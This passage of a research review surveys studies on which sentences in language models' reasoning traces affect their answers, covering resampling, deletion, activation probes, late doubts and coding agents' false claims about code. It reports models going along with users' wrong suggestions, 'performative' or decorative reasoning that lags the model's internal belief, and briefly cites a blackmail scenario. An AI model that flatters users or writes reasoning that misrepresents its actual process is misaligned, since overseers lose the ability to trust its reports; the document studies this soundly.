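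Part of this contrast follows from the definition. The model resisted the user in 408 of 509 traces, or 80%. If it is already right 80% of the time from some point, no sentence can raise that share by 50 points, but one can lower it by that much. Duszenko also counts a surprising 1,462 sentences that committed the model to the wrong answer, or almost three per trace. The share of correct answers can fall by 50 points only twice before it has to recover, so it must have swung back and forth a good deal. With only 20 rollouts on each side, some of these anchors will also be due to chance.

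Claude Opus 4.5 sorted these sentences into six kinds. Plausible but wrong arguments make up the largest, at 41%, and another 22% go along with the user's suggestion. In 18%, the model expresses doubt but settles on the wrong answer anyway. The scheme has no category for plans and covers only sentences that led the model to a wrong answer, so it can't show whether plans and doubts matter more than other sentences.

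*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives more direct support to the 2025 finding on knowledge questions, though its evidence comes only from attention. It uses receiver heads to find influential sentences in traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH and MMLU, and Google's Gemini 3 to assign the sentence types of Bogdan and colleagues. Many of the influential sentences were plans or reflections on the reasoning itself.

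Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a reason not to generalize from one kind of task to another. They removed one unit of a trace at a time and measured how much the probability of each later unit changed. In two of their four models, the distilled ones also used in the resampling experiment, the influence of steps on later text was roughly constant in the middle of the trace. Towards the end, it fell on grade-school word problems but rose on logic puzzles and the broader MMLU-Pro questions.

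Wei and colleagues did not sort the steps by type, and their method shows which steps the later text relies on, but not which ones change the answer. The finding still matters for ranking types of steps, because self checks tend to come late and so could look unimportant on word problems and important on logic puzzles merely because of their position.

### Coding agents

An agent that repairs software alternates between reasoning and actions such as opening a file, changing code or running a test. Much of what it needs to know is in files it has not yet read, so it can't rely on recall. This could favour agents that explore the files and check before they change code.

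*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across agents. Agents that spent their first ten steps mostly on edits solved fewer. Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about the tenth step, while the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing almost immediately. The strong agents also spent 35% to 37% of their steps checking their work, while the weak ones spent 12% to 19%.

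These correlations compare different agents, and the better agents run on newer models that are better in other ways too. They don't show that a weak agent would solve more tasks if it waited or checked more. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts agents' reasoning into eight types and finds that at higher reasoning effort, the share spent on drawing conclusions from known information can fall, while the share spent on retrieving, interpreting, verifying and recovering from errors can rise. These shares show where the extra effort goes, but not how much each type of step influences the result. The scheme usefully counts a step as a plan only if it sets the overall approach, so choosing the next action doesn't qualify. This rule would have excluded the announcements of routine steps that GPT-4o labelled as plans in the base-16 trace.

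The most substantial evidence from coding concerns factual claims about the task rather than plans or doubts. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. From the 400 runs, they extracted every claim about the task that they could check against the code or its documentation, an average of 191 per run. At least 9.6% were false. Most of the false claims misstated what existing code does. In one case, the agent claimed that the code already handled every email field of a certain form, when it handled only the first two.

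Nearly all successful runs also contained false claims, so most false claims did no harm. But when the experimenters examined the defects in the 188 incorrect patches by hand, they traced 127 of the patches back to a false claim. They then replayed these runs and corrected the claim just before the agent submitted its work, and the agent fixed the defect in 89.0% of cases. Correcting all such claims solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the fix didn't affect the tests.

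This experiment tests something different from the work in mathematics, so the results need not contradict each other, even though a claim about existing code is closest to a recalled fact. A model that misreads a file may write the same false claim in nearly every rollout, and resampling would then give the claim a score near zero even though it ruins the patch. Correcting the claim from outside gives the agent information it lacked, and only this kind of test can detect an error that the model always makes. The study doesn't cover plans, so it can't show whether a different plan would have led the agent to read the file again.

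A study by He and colleagues came closest to repeating the resampling experiment on agents. It used 499 runs, drawn from 12 code repositories, in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. The researchers restarted the runs from selected points and compared the results. The effects of single steps were too weak to pinpoint with the number of replays they could run. Whether a run's outcome could vary depended mainly on the task, not on the particular step.

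They also showed the complete run to a language model and asked it to judge which steps were to blame. Its judgments shifted systematically when it could see what happened afterwards. This supports the earlier worry about GPT-4o, which labelled each sentence in mathematics with the rest of the trace in view. The null result applies only to the steps that He and colleagues replayed, which are actions such as opening a file. A plan that shaped 20 of these actions did not receive a score of its own.

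## Deleting steps to see which ones the answer needs

Resampling shows what happens when a model writes something else at a given point, but not whether the final answer still depends on a sentence once the rest of the trace is there. In April 2026, Nikankin and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences from finished traces and checking whether the model still reached the right answer. They count the steps they can't delete without losing the right answer as important, and call them the core reasoning subsequence.

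They used five open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo-3-7B-Think. The problems came from MATH-500 and from HARP, a set of 4,780 mathematics problems at six levels of difficulty. Testing a deletion takes five short answers instead of 100 complete rollouts, so they could analyse about 7,000 traces, compared with 20 in the main resampling experiment. A step is roughly a sentence in both experiments.

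### Which traces they kept

For each problem, the model wrote one trace of up to 8,000 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Nikankin and colleagues kept the trace only if it ended in the right answer and the model needed the reasoning. To check whether the reasoning was needed, they asked for the answer five times without it and dropped the problem if the model was right more than once.

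Next they removed shortcut steps, which are sentences that either state the answer, such as "So the answer is -21", or let the model answer correctly when given only the problem and that sentence. They dropped the whole trace if the remaining sentences no longer led to the answer.

This filter removed most of the traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B finished 453 of its 500 traces on MATH-500. It needed to reason on 339 of those problems and got 291 of them right, but only 121 traces still gave the answer without their shortcuts. The filter also affects any comparison of sentence types. The calculation that produces the final number often gives the answer away by itself, so some of the most decisive calculations are left out of the comparison.

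Finally, they cut each trace to the shortest opening part from which the model could already answer. This prefix covered 34% to 37% of the sentences for OLMo-3 and 49% to 64% for the other models. Checks that the model writes after reaching its answer mostly fall outside the prefix, so the experiment can't show whether they matter.

### Sufficiency and attainability

Two scores decide whether a deletion stands. Sufficiency is the share of right answers when the model has to answer straight after the shortened trace:

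sufficiency(T) = right answers in 5 attempts / 5

Here T is the set of remaining sentences, in their original order. The experimenters write the opening of the final statement ("So the answer is") for the model, so this is forced answering on an edited trace. The model therefore can't redo a deleted calculation before it answers.

Sufficiency alone would reward a bad solution. A trace with nothing in it but "The answer is 19" would score perfectly, although the model would hardly ever write that straight after a hard question. Attainability therefore measures how natural the shortened trace would be for the model. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, with 1 for text that the model would predict with certainty and higher values for less predictable text:

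attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace))

In a hypothetical example, the full trace has a perplexity of 1.3 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 5.3. A shortened trace with a perplexity of 1.7 then has an attainability of 1 − 0.4/4, or 0.90. If its perplexity were 2.5, its attainability would be 0.70. A deletion is kept only if sufficiency and attainability are both at least 0.8. For sufficiency, that means at least four right answers out of five.

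### The order of deletion

A prefix of 40 sentences has about a trillion possible subsets, so the experimenters delete sentences in a particular order instead of searching for the best subset. Their main method has two stages.

1. Estimate how strongly each sentence influences each later one, using gradients, which show how much the probability of the later text would respond to small changes in the earlier text. Start from the last sentence of the prefix and work backwards, keeping the sentences that most influence the ones already kept. Delete all the others together.
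2. Try deleting each remaining sentence in turn, beginning with the least influential. If a deletion fails either threshold, put the sentence back and try it again later. Stop when no sentence can go.

They compared this with deleting sentences in random order, and with a method in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the sentences that don't contribute and ranks the rest. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the prefix, so a lower figure means the method deleted more.

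| Model | HARP: activations | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: activations | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
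| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the activation-based core is 18.0% to 30.8% of the prefix. That is roughly 10 to 13 sentences for every model, although the average trace ranges from 68 sentences for gpt-oss-20b to 170 for OLMo-3. Most of the difference in length between these models is text that the answer doesn't need.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model's internal signals are a better guide to which steps are important than the text is, but the evidence in the table is fairly thin. The activation-based order beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by 2 to 4 points, and the random order did better on HARP with OLMo-3. Gemini's order did worse than the random order every time, by 5 to 12 points, possibly because Gemini judges which steps the argument logically needs, while the model can often fill in a missing step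 if enough of the surrounding text remains.

Since a random order does almost as well, the size of the core depends mostly on how repetitive the traces are. A repetitive trace can also have several cores. In the base-16 trace described earlier, the model worked out 419,430 twice. An experimenter could probably delete either calculation but not both, and whichever one they tried to delete later would count as important.

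In a separate test, Nikankin and colleagues deleted one step at a time from an otherwise intact trace. They also tried replacing the step with filler, paraphrasing it and averaging out its activations. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected the answer. A step in the core is therefore necessary only after most of the other steps have been removed. This agrees with the older finding that single steps are often dispensable. It also agrees with *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, in which Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated each step's causal contribution to the model's prediction. They found that only a small subset of steps drives the prediction, and they call the others decorative.

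### Predicting importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues next tested whether they could identify the important steps from a model's activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations at one step whether that step is removable. Half of the test steps were removable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their standard probe was right for 80.0% to 83.8% of steps, depending on the model and the problem set. Gemini, which classified the steps by reading the text, was right at most about 60% of the time, even when it was given the whole trace.

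The activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so the signal is present before the model writes the later steps that will use the current one. The signal also depends on the earlier text, since the probe's accuracy on HARP fell to between 57% and 73% when the model processed each step in isolation.

If the probes had only learned the gradient-based ranking that produced their labels, using them to predict importance would be circular. To rule this out, the experimenters instead trained probes on labels from the random-order deletions, and these probes reached 74.9% to 82.6% accuracy. Accuracy was at chance with randomly assigned labels. This is good evidence that the probes detect something about whether the answer needs a step.

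The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high, though. The probes were trained and tested only on clear cases, which were the steps deleted in the first stage and the steps in the core. Another 40% to 53% of each prefix lies in between, and the experimenters left it out because they see importance as a matter of degree. They also split the labelled steps at random into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each trace in a single set, so a probe could be tested on steps from a trace it was partly trained on. And they reported the best test accuracy over the 30 rounds of training.

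The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret because its prompt described what removable sentences tend to look like. According to the prompt, a removable sentence "expresses uncertainty" or "narrates the approach", while an essential one introduces or computes something that a later sentence uses. The prompt therefore gave Gemini nearly the opposite of the 2025 ranking, with doubts and plans as the removable types. Gemini's low accuracy suggests that this rule of thumb is poor, but it doesn't show that the text lacks the information needed to identify removable sentences.

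Another of their experiments suggests that the text does contain information about a step's importance. They gave one model's traces to a different model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and predicted the first model's labels about as accurately as before, even though the second model had only the text to work from. A probe can thus extract importance from the text even though judges have trouble seeing it there. Du and colleagues found that judges also fall well short of the achievable accuracy when predicting a step's advantage, which is another measure of importance.

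But the models don't seem to encode importance in the same way. When the experimenters translated one model's activations into another's and reused the second model's probe, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 70%.

### The weak link with step type

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether simple features of a step could explain the probes' predictions. The features were the step's position, its length, how many numbers and arithmetic symbols it contains, how much it repeats earlier steps, how closely it matches the problem, and whether it is filler, verification, planning, computation or fact retrieval. In all five models, each feature correlated only weakly with the predictions. A regression on all the features did better than chance but much worse than the probes.

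This is the closest the experiment comes to testing the 2025 claim, and it gives no support to the idea that plans and doubts are special. It is a weak test, though, partly because the categories are lists of phrases. A step counts as planning if it contains wording such as "the plan is" or "I should", and as verification if it contains "wait" or "double check". A plan that starts with "Alternatively" or "Let me try" matches no list, and neither does a line of algebra with no words. "Hmm" counts as filler, so doubts are split between two categories. Such mislabelling pulls correlations towards zero. The features were also compared with the probe's predictions, which are wrong for about a fifth of the steps, rather than with the labels from the deletions.

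In a sample of 60 labelled steps by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, 30 are removable and 30 belong to the core. About a dozen of the removable steps announce a move or raise a question without working anything out, such as "Solve congruences" and "But we must check: Did we compute correctly?" Only about five of the core steps do so, including "Let's compute vectors". These counts depend on how one reads the borderline cases, and the sample deliberately includes equal numbers of steps that the probe got right and wrong. Even so, plans and doubts look more removable than calculations here, the reverse of their order under resampling.

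The sample also shows why a step's type alone predicts so little. "Wait sign: -4xy?" can be removed, but another step that opens with "Wait" belongs to the core. Both would be labeled as doubt, but the second goes on to calculate that 8² + 15² is 289, or 17², and the rest of the solution probably needs that sum. The experimenters also looked for a taxonomy of steps by function, based on how strongly each intervention disturbed the activations of later steps, but found none.

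### Removable plans that still decide the answer

A plan can be removable and still score high in resampling. In one of the HARP problems, Chandler wants a bicycle that costs $500, has $100 from his birthday and earns $16 a week. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generates a sentence about setting up an equation for the number of weeks, then writes 16w = 400 and divides. Deleting that sentence should not affect the answer, because the equation is still there. Deleting the equation too would be more likely to change the answer, especially as the model has to answer immediately.

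The plan may still be the reason the equation exists. The decision to convert to decimal in the base-16 trace is a stronger example than the bicycle. It scored highest in its trace under resampling, but a reader can reach the answer, 19, without it once the 28 sentences that carry it out are written.

Attainability could keep some plans in the core, because deleting a plan raises the perplexity of what follows if the next calculation would be unexpected without it. In practice this seldom seems to matter. The size of the core hardly changed when the experimenters set the attainability threshold at 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, and grew only at 0.99. They consider the extra steps at 0.99 inessential because those steps only keep the text close to what the model would normally write. But under resampling, a plan works by making the next steps likely, so it would be worth knowing how many of the extra steps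 are plans.

Deleting doubts raises a similar problem. In the base-16 trace, the model questions its early answer of 20 before it changes method. If an experimenter deletes the passage that leads to 20, the doubts about it have nothing left to correct and can be deleted too. The shortened trace reaches 19 directly. It shows that a correct solution can be written without doubts, but not that this model would have found one without them.

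The choice of traces adds to this, because every trace in the experiment ends in the right answer. A plan that led the model to a wrong answer, or a doubt that made it abandon a correct result, can therefore never count as important. The 8,000-token limit has a similar effect because it excludes long unfinished traces, which are probably where changes of plan are most common. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed to finish 44% of its HARP traces. However, deletion can rank steps on problems that a model always solves once it reasons, where every resampling score would be close to zero.

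### Predicting resampling scores, and failures

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) trains probes on a model's activations to predict how important each sentence is under resampling, the measure behind the 2025 finding. Its abstract describes the probes' accuracy as reliable. The probes are meant to avoid the hundreds of rollouts that resampling needs for each problem. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) has the same aim. It does the resampling once, to train a model that estimates the same statistics from a single trace.

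The ICML abstract reports no results by sentence type, so it neither supports nor weakens the claim about plans and doubts. It argues that if importance scores can be predicted from activations, they probably reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. That is reasonable, but the same argument applies to scores based on deletion, which probes also predict well. If the two kinds of score rank plans differently, we can't use predictability from activations to choose between the rankings. A direct comparison would mean scoring every sentence in one set of traces by both methods and training a probe on each set of scores.

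Activations seem to be less informative about traces that go wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied incorrect traces by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran several rollouts from points along each trace to find the step after which the model had almost no chance of reaching the right answer. No single probe located this step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs.

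Features of the text also worked nearly as well as the activations for a simpler task, predicting whether a trace had ended correctly. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven of these features, including how often the model verified or backtracked. It scored a correct trace higher than an incorrect one about 77% of the time, compared with 81% for a probe on the activations. No problem had traces in both the training and test data, so this test was stricter than the one that gave the 80% result for removable steps.

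Their steps were at least 400 tokens long, so each probably mixes plans, calculations and doubts. The step at which a trace fails is also hard to detect as it happens, because it depends on whether the model recovers later. For example, a sign error is fatal only if the model never corrects it.

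## Doubt voiced after the answer is settled

Reasoning models often keep questioning an answer after they have reached it. In the base-16 trace, the model had the right number by sentence 41 and then rechecked it for about 30 more sentences. These late doubts matter for the 2025 finding because Bogdan and colleagues excluded every sentence written after more than 98% of rollouts agreed on an answer. If most doubts come after that point, the high average for uncertainty management describes only a minority of them.

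In June 2026, Scalena and colleagues measured where in a trace models settle on an answer. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

### The commitment boundary

They forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and recorded the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the first token of the answer it reaches with the full trace. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

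i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Here pᵢ is the confidence after i sentences. Suppose it is 0.05 before the first sentence and 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 after each of the six sentences. The boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.75. The next largest rise is 0.04.

Every trace has a largest rise, so the evidence that models settle suddenly is the size of that rise. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Its position depended more on the model than on the set of problems. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values in every trace.

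Doubt is about as common after the boundary as before it. Scalena and colleagues counted the sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and found similar shares on both sides. For example, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences begin with "but" both before and after the boundary. If doubts are spread evenly, roughly four out of five in Gemma's traces come after the model has settled.

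Before the boundary, models that were stopped early often gave a different answer from their final one, with high confidence. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when they contained such a temporary answer and 306 when they didn't. Separate traces on the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers. A doubt could plausibly redirect the model in this part of the trace, but the experiment doesn't test whether doubts caused the changes in answer.

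The choice of traces favours the claim that later text has no effect. Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, which excludes nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer. Doubts that lead the model to abandon a correct result therefore rarely appear in the data. They also dropped traces in which a different intermediate answer started with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can. This removed 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025, all of which contained at least one intermediate answer.

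Part of the result also follows from how the boundary is defined. If a late doubt leads the model to a new answer, confidence in that answer rises after the doubt, so the boundary usually falls after it too. The doubts after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that didn't change the answer. The experiment still shows that there are many of them, and that a reader can't recognize them by their wording.

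Stopping a model soon after it settles on an answer gives a rough check on how much the later text contributes. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on gpt-oss-20b's activations to detect when the model had reached its final answer. Stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the probe detecting an answer too early, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of the later text.

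### Changing the numbers on each side

Scalena and colleagues then altered gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5 from a random share of the numbers, and forced the model to answer. The table shows how often it still gave its original final answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
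| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. When the experimenters corrupted the early numbers, they cut the trace off at the boundary, so the model saw only the corrupted text. When they corrupted the late numbers, they kept the whole trace, including an intact copy of everything up to the boundary, so the model could read its answer from the untouched part.

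The boundary sentence probably often contains the answer, because the model can give the answer once it has written that sentence. With 20% of the numbers changed, an answer stated there has about a one in five chance of being wrong. This alone could account for around half of the 39% of runs in which corrupting the early text changed the answer.

The model lost its answer in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong, even though it had an intact copy to read from. So it uses the later text to some extent. A third condition, with the numbers before the boundary corrupted and the later checks left intact, would show whether that text can also help. If the model then recovered its answer, the checks would be a backup that it normally doesn't need.

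Zhao and colleagues, whose number-changing method Scalena and colleagues adopted, ran a similar test. They altered the numbers in every step before a given step, then compared the model's answers with that step intact and with it altered too. In one example, the model followed a correct self-check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored a correct self-check and answered wrongly. A late check can therefore correct an answer, but the model doesn't always use it.

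They also found that later steps had more influence on average than earlier ones. The final stretch could still have no effect on the answer, because their score averages how much a step matters when the earlier text is sound with how much it matters when that text is corrupted. A late step that restates the result can matter a lot in the second case even if it adds nothing in the first.

### Whether a settled answer can still change

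Forced answering gives credit to the sentence that completes a calculation, not the one where the model chose it. In the base-16 trace, it would probably place the commitment boundary near sentence 41 rather than at the plan in sentence 13. The boundary therefore shows when a trace contains enough to answer from, but it can't be used to rank the plans, doubts and calculations that led there.

It also shows only what happened in the one trace that the model wrote. Learning whether later doubts could have changed the answer takes resampling, which Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They compare two probabilities:

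loss from continuing = P(right if stopped now) − P(right if the model continues)

The probability that a trace will end correctly is not enough to decide whether to stop. Two traces may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Continuing lowers the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and raises it in the second.

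Every 512 tokens, the experimenters forced an answer in a separate copy of the trace and let the original continue. They chose the first point within 2,048 tokens where a forced answer was right, regardless of how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each.

At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended with the right answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2), with the losses concentrated at a few points. At the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations ended correctly, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Late text could still overturn an answer at these points, and an analysis restricted to traces that end correctly would miss most such cases.

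The experiment covers only answers that were already right. On longer traces, more reasoning often helped. Zhou and colleagues followed traces that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and measured forced-answer accuracy on the same traces at each step. Accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. These gains come from everything the models wrote in that stretch, not just their doubts.

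#### A false doubt inserted on purpose

At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues also inserted a doubt directly. They added a sentence beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier", followed by a claim that the answer was a wrong value, and measured the effect in both ways.

| Measure | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Forced answer just after the false doubt | 32.2% |
| Final answer when the model continues after it | 93.6% |
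| Final answer when the model continues without it | 94.4% |

When the model was forced to answer, the doubt had a large effect, and the model repeated the wrong value in 64.4% of cases. But the doubt made almost no difference to the final answer, because the model recovered as it continued reasoning. Forced answering can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a doubt, just as it understates the effect of a plan.

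The experimenters wrote the doubt by hand, though. A doubt that the model produced unprompted might be harder to overcome, as Macar and colleagues found in the blackmail scenario.

#### Different definitions of a settled answer

How much of a trace comes after the answer is settled depends on how "settled" is defined. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts the answer as settled at the first step where a forced answer matches the final one, even if the model later abandons that answer and comes back to it. Across five models, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after that step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires every later forced answer to be right as well, and finds that the answer settles near the end of the trace.

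| Work | The answer is settled when | Position in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | A forced answer first matches the final answer | 41–52% of tokens come after it |
| Scalena and colleagues | Confidence makes its largest rise | After 13–23% of tokens (Gemma) or 43–68% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | This forced answer and all later ones are right | Mostly near the end |

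Under the strictest definition, one wrong forced answer late in the trace moves the settling point to after that answer. In its test, one version of a model also answers from traces that another version may have written. Neither feature makes the result wrong, but the three positions don't describe the same event, and the works use different models and tasks.

The evidence that late rechecking seldom changes an answer is more consistent. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined reflections in eight models, meaning the passages where a model returns to an answer it has already proposed. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so much of the rechecking happened where there was little to correct.

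*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps written after models had committed to an answer, in 314 traces. The answer never changed, and in 90.1% of the steps its probability barely moved. The paper concludes that these steps are empty continuation rather than real checking. But a real check of a correct answer would also leave the answer unchanged, so a flat probability doesn't show which one occurred. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to plant an error and see whether the model finds it.

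### Backtracking and the model's internal belief

A doubt that doesn't change the answer could still reflect real uncertainty in the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, both much larger than the models in most of the experiments on sentence types. They trained probes to predict, from the activations in the trace so far, which of four options the model would finally choose. They used the probability a probe gave its top option as a measure of the model's internal confidence.

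They compared the probes with forced answering and with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad MMLU exam, the probes and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while Gemini often couldn't predict it until later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved together.

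Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of Gemini changed over the trace. A score of zero means that the text reveals the answer at the same rate as the activations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning partly lagged behind what the probe could detect on hard questions too. They call reasoning that lags in this way performative.

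They then had Gemini mark the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They classed a trace as high-confidence if the probe gave its leading answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The table shows the number of marked steps per 100 steps on MMLU-Redux.

| Model | High-confidence traces | Marked steps in these traces | Marked steps in other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
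| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

These moments were about twice as common when the model's internal confidence was lower. This is decent evidence that voiced doubt partly tracks uncertainty, but it doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. By the published rates, roughly 15% of DeepSeek-R1's marked steps and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's were in high-confidence traces. The lower-confidence traces need not contain a large shift either, since that group includes any trace whose probe confidence climbs steadily from 80% to 99%.

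Two of their examples show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 favoured one option with over 90% confidence from the start, yet it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, it first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

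Most traces are less clear-cut than the Python one. Boppana and colleagues looked for marked steps within 10 steps of a shift in the probe. They defined a shift as a 20% change in the probe's leading probability between consecutive steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one. The reverse pattern, a shift following a marked step, was rare. On GPQA-Diamond, the link between shifts and doubts disappeared for DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b was less likely to write a marked step after a shift than without one. The results also changed with the window size and the shift threshold.

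The evidence that doubt goes with a change in belief comes mainly from easier questions, where models have the least need to reason. The comparison of high-confidence traces covers only MMLU-Redux. The probes were also trained on that dataset, so some of the disagreement on GPQA-Diamond may come from applying them to unfamiliar questions. It is still unclear whether voiced doubt tracks the model's internal belief on difficult problems like those Bogdan and colleagues chose.

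The order of events on MMLU-Redux also affects how to interpret the 2025 finding. If DeepSeek-R1 changes its leaning before it writes "Wait", the doubt reflects a change that the earlier text caused. Resampling that sentence should then have little effect, because the earlier text stays in place. The high scores for doubts in the mathematics experiment suggest that at least some doubts do more than reflect a change, though the scores come from much smaller models.

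### Doubts that the 2025 ranking included

The 98% cut-off and the commitment boundary fall at different points in a trace. Resampling can show that an answer is settled once the model has chosen a sound method, before forced answering does. The opposite happened in the base-16 trace, where some rollouts still went wrong well after the likely commitment boundary. Bogdan and colleagues therefore probably counted at least some of the doubts that come after that boundary.

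They chose problems with mixed results, which makes such cases more likely, whereas most of the points that Zhou and colleagues tested were safe. An answer that looks settled is probably less secure on the 10 mathematics problems than on an average problem from MATH-500. This could also help explain why banning doubt words hurt the distilled models only slightly on easy benchmarks but much more on AIME 2025.

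In a model that settles as early as Gemma, counting the excluded late doubts could substantially lower the average for uncertainty management. But the ranking would not necessarily change, because models also repeat calculations after they have settled, and counting those would lower the average for active computation too. Whether the ranking changes depends on how plans, doubts and calculations are split between the parts of the trace before and after the model settles. Scalena and colleagues measured this only by counting the opening words of sentences.

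## Step types compared by their change in the odds of the answer

The main resampling experiment ranked sentence types using two related models and 10 problems. In September 2026 Du and colleagues reported a much larger test. They resampled from every step of about 6,100 traces by Qwen3 models, sorted the steps into nearly the same types, and scored each step by its advantage.

Advantage is a term from reinforcement learning, where it helps to decide which moves deserve credit for a result. It combines two probabilities:

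V(s) = P(target answer | text so far, s)

Q(s, a) = P(target answer | s followed by the step a)

The first is the value of the text so far. The advantage of the step is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The target can be the correct answer or the trace's final answer, right or wrong. Du and colleagues call the second version self-advantage and use it for most of their results because it shows what led the model to its answer.

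In the earlier invented example of counterfactual importance, 90 of the 100 rollouts that kept a sentence reached the correct answer, compared with 70 of the 100 that started just before it. The sentence's advantage is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A negative advantage means the step made the target answer less likely.

### Advantage and counterfactual importance

Du and colleagues object to KL divergence because it has no sign and because it can rise with changes among answers that are irrelevant to the question. Suppose that just before a step 40% of rollouts end in 12, 50% in 15 and 10% in 18, and that the step swaps the shares of 15 and 18. If 12 is the target, the advantage of the step is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.64. That is a fault if one wants to measure progress toward the target, but not if one is looking for turning points, because the step did change the model's most likely answer.

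The two measures can also disagree about a step that the model would almost always write. The value before a step averages over the rollouts in which the model writes the same step anyway and those in which it writes something else. If π is the chance that it writes the same step, then:

V(s) = π × Q(s, a) + (1 − π) × Q(s, other steps)

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives:

A(s, a) = (1 − π) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, other steps)]

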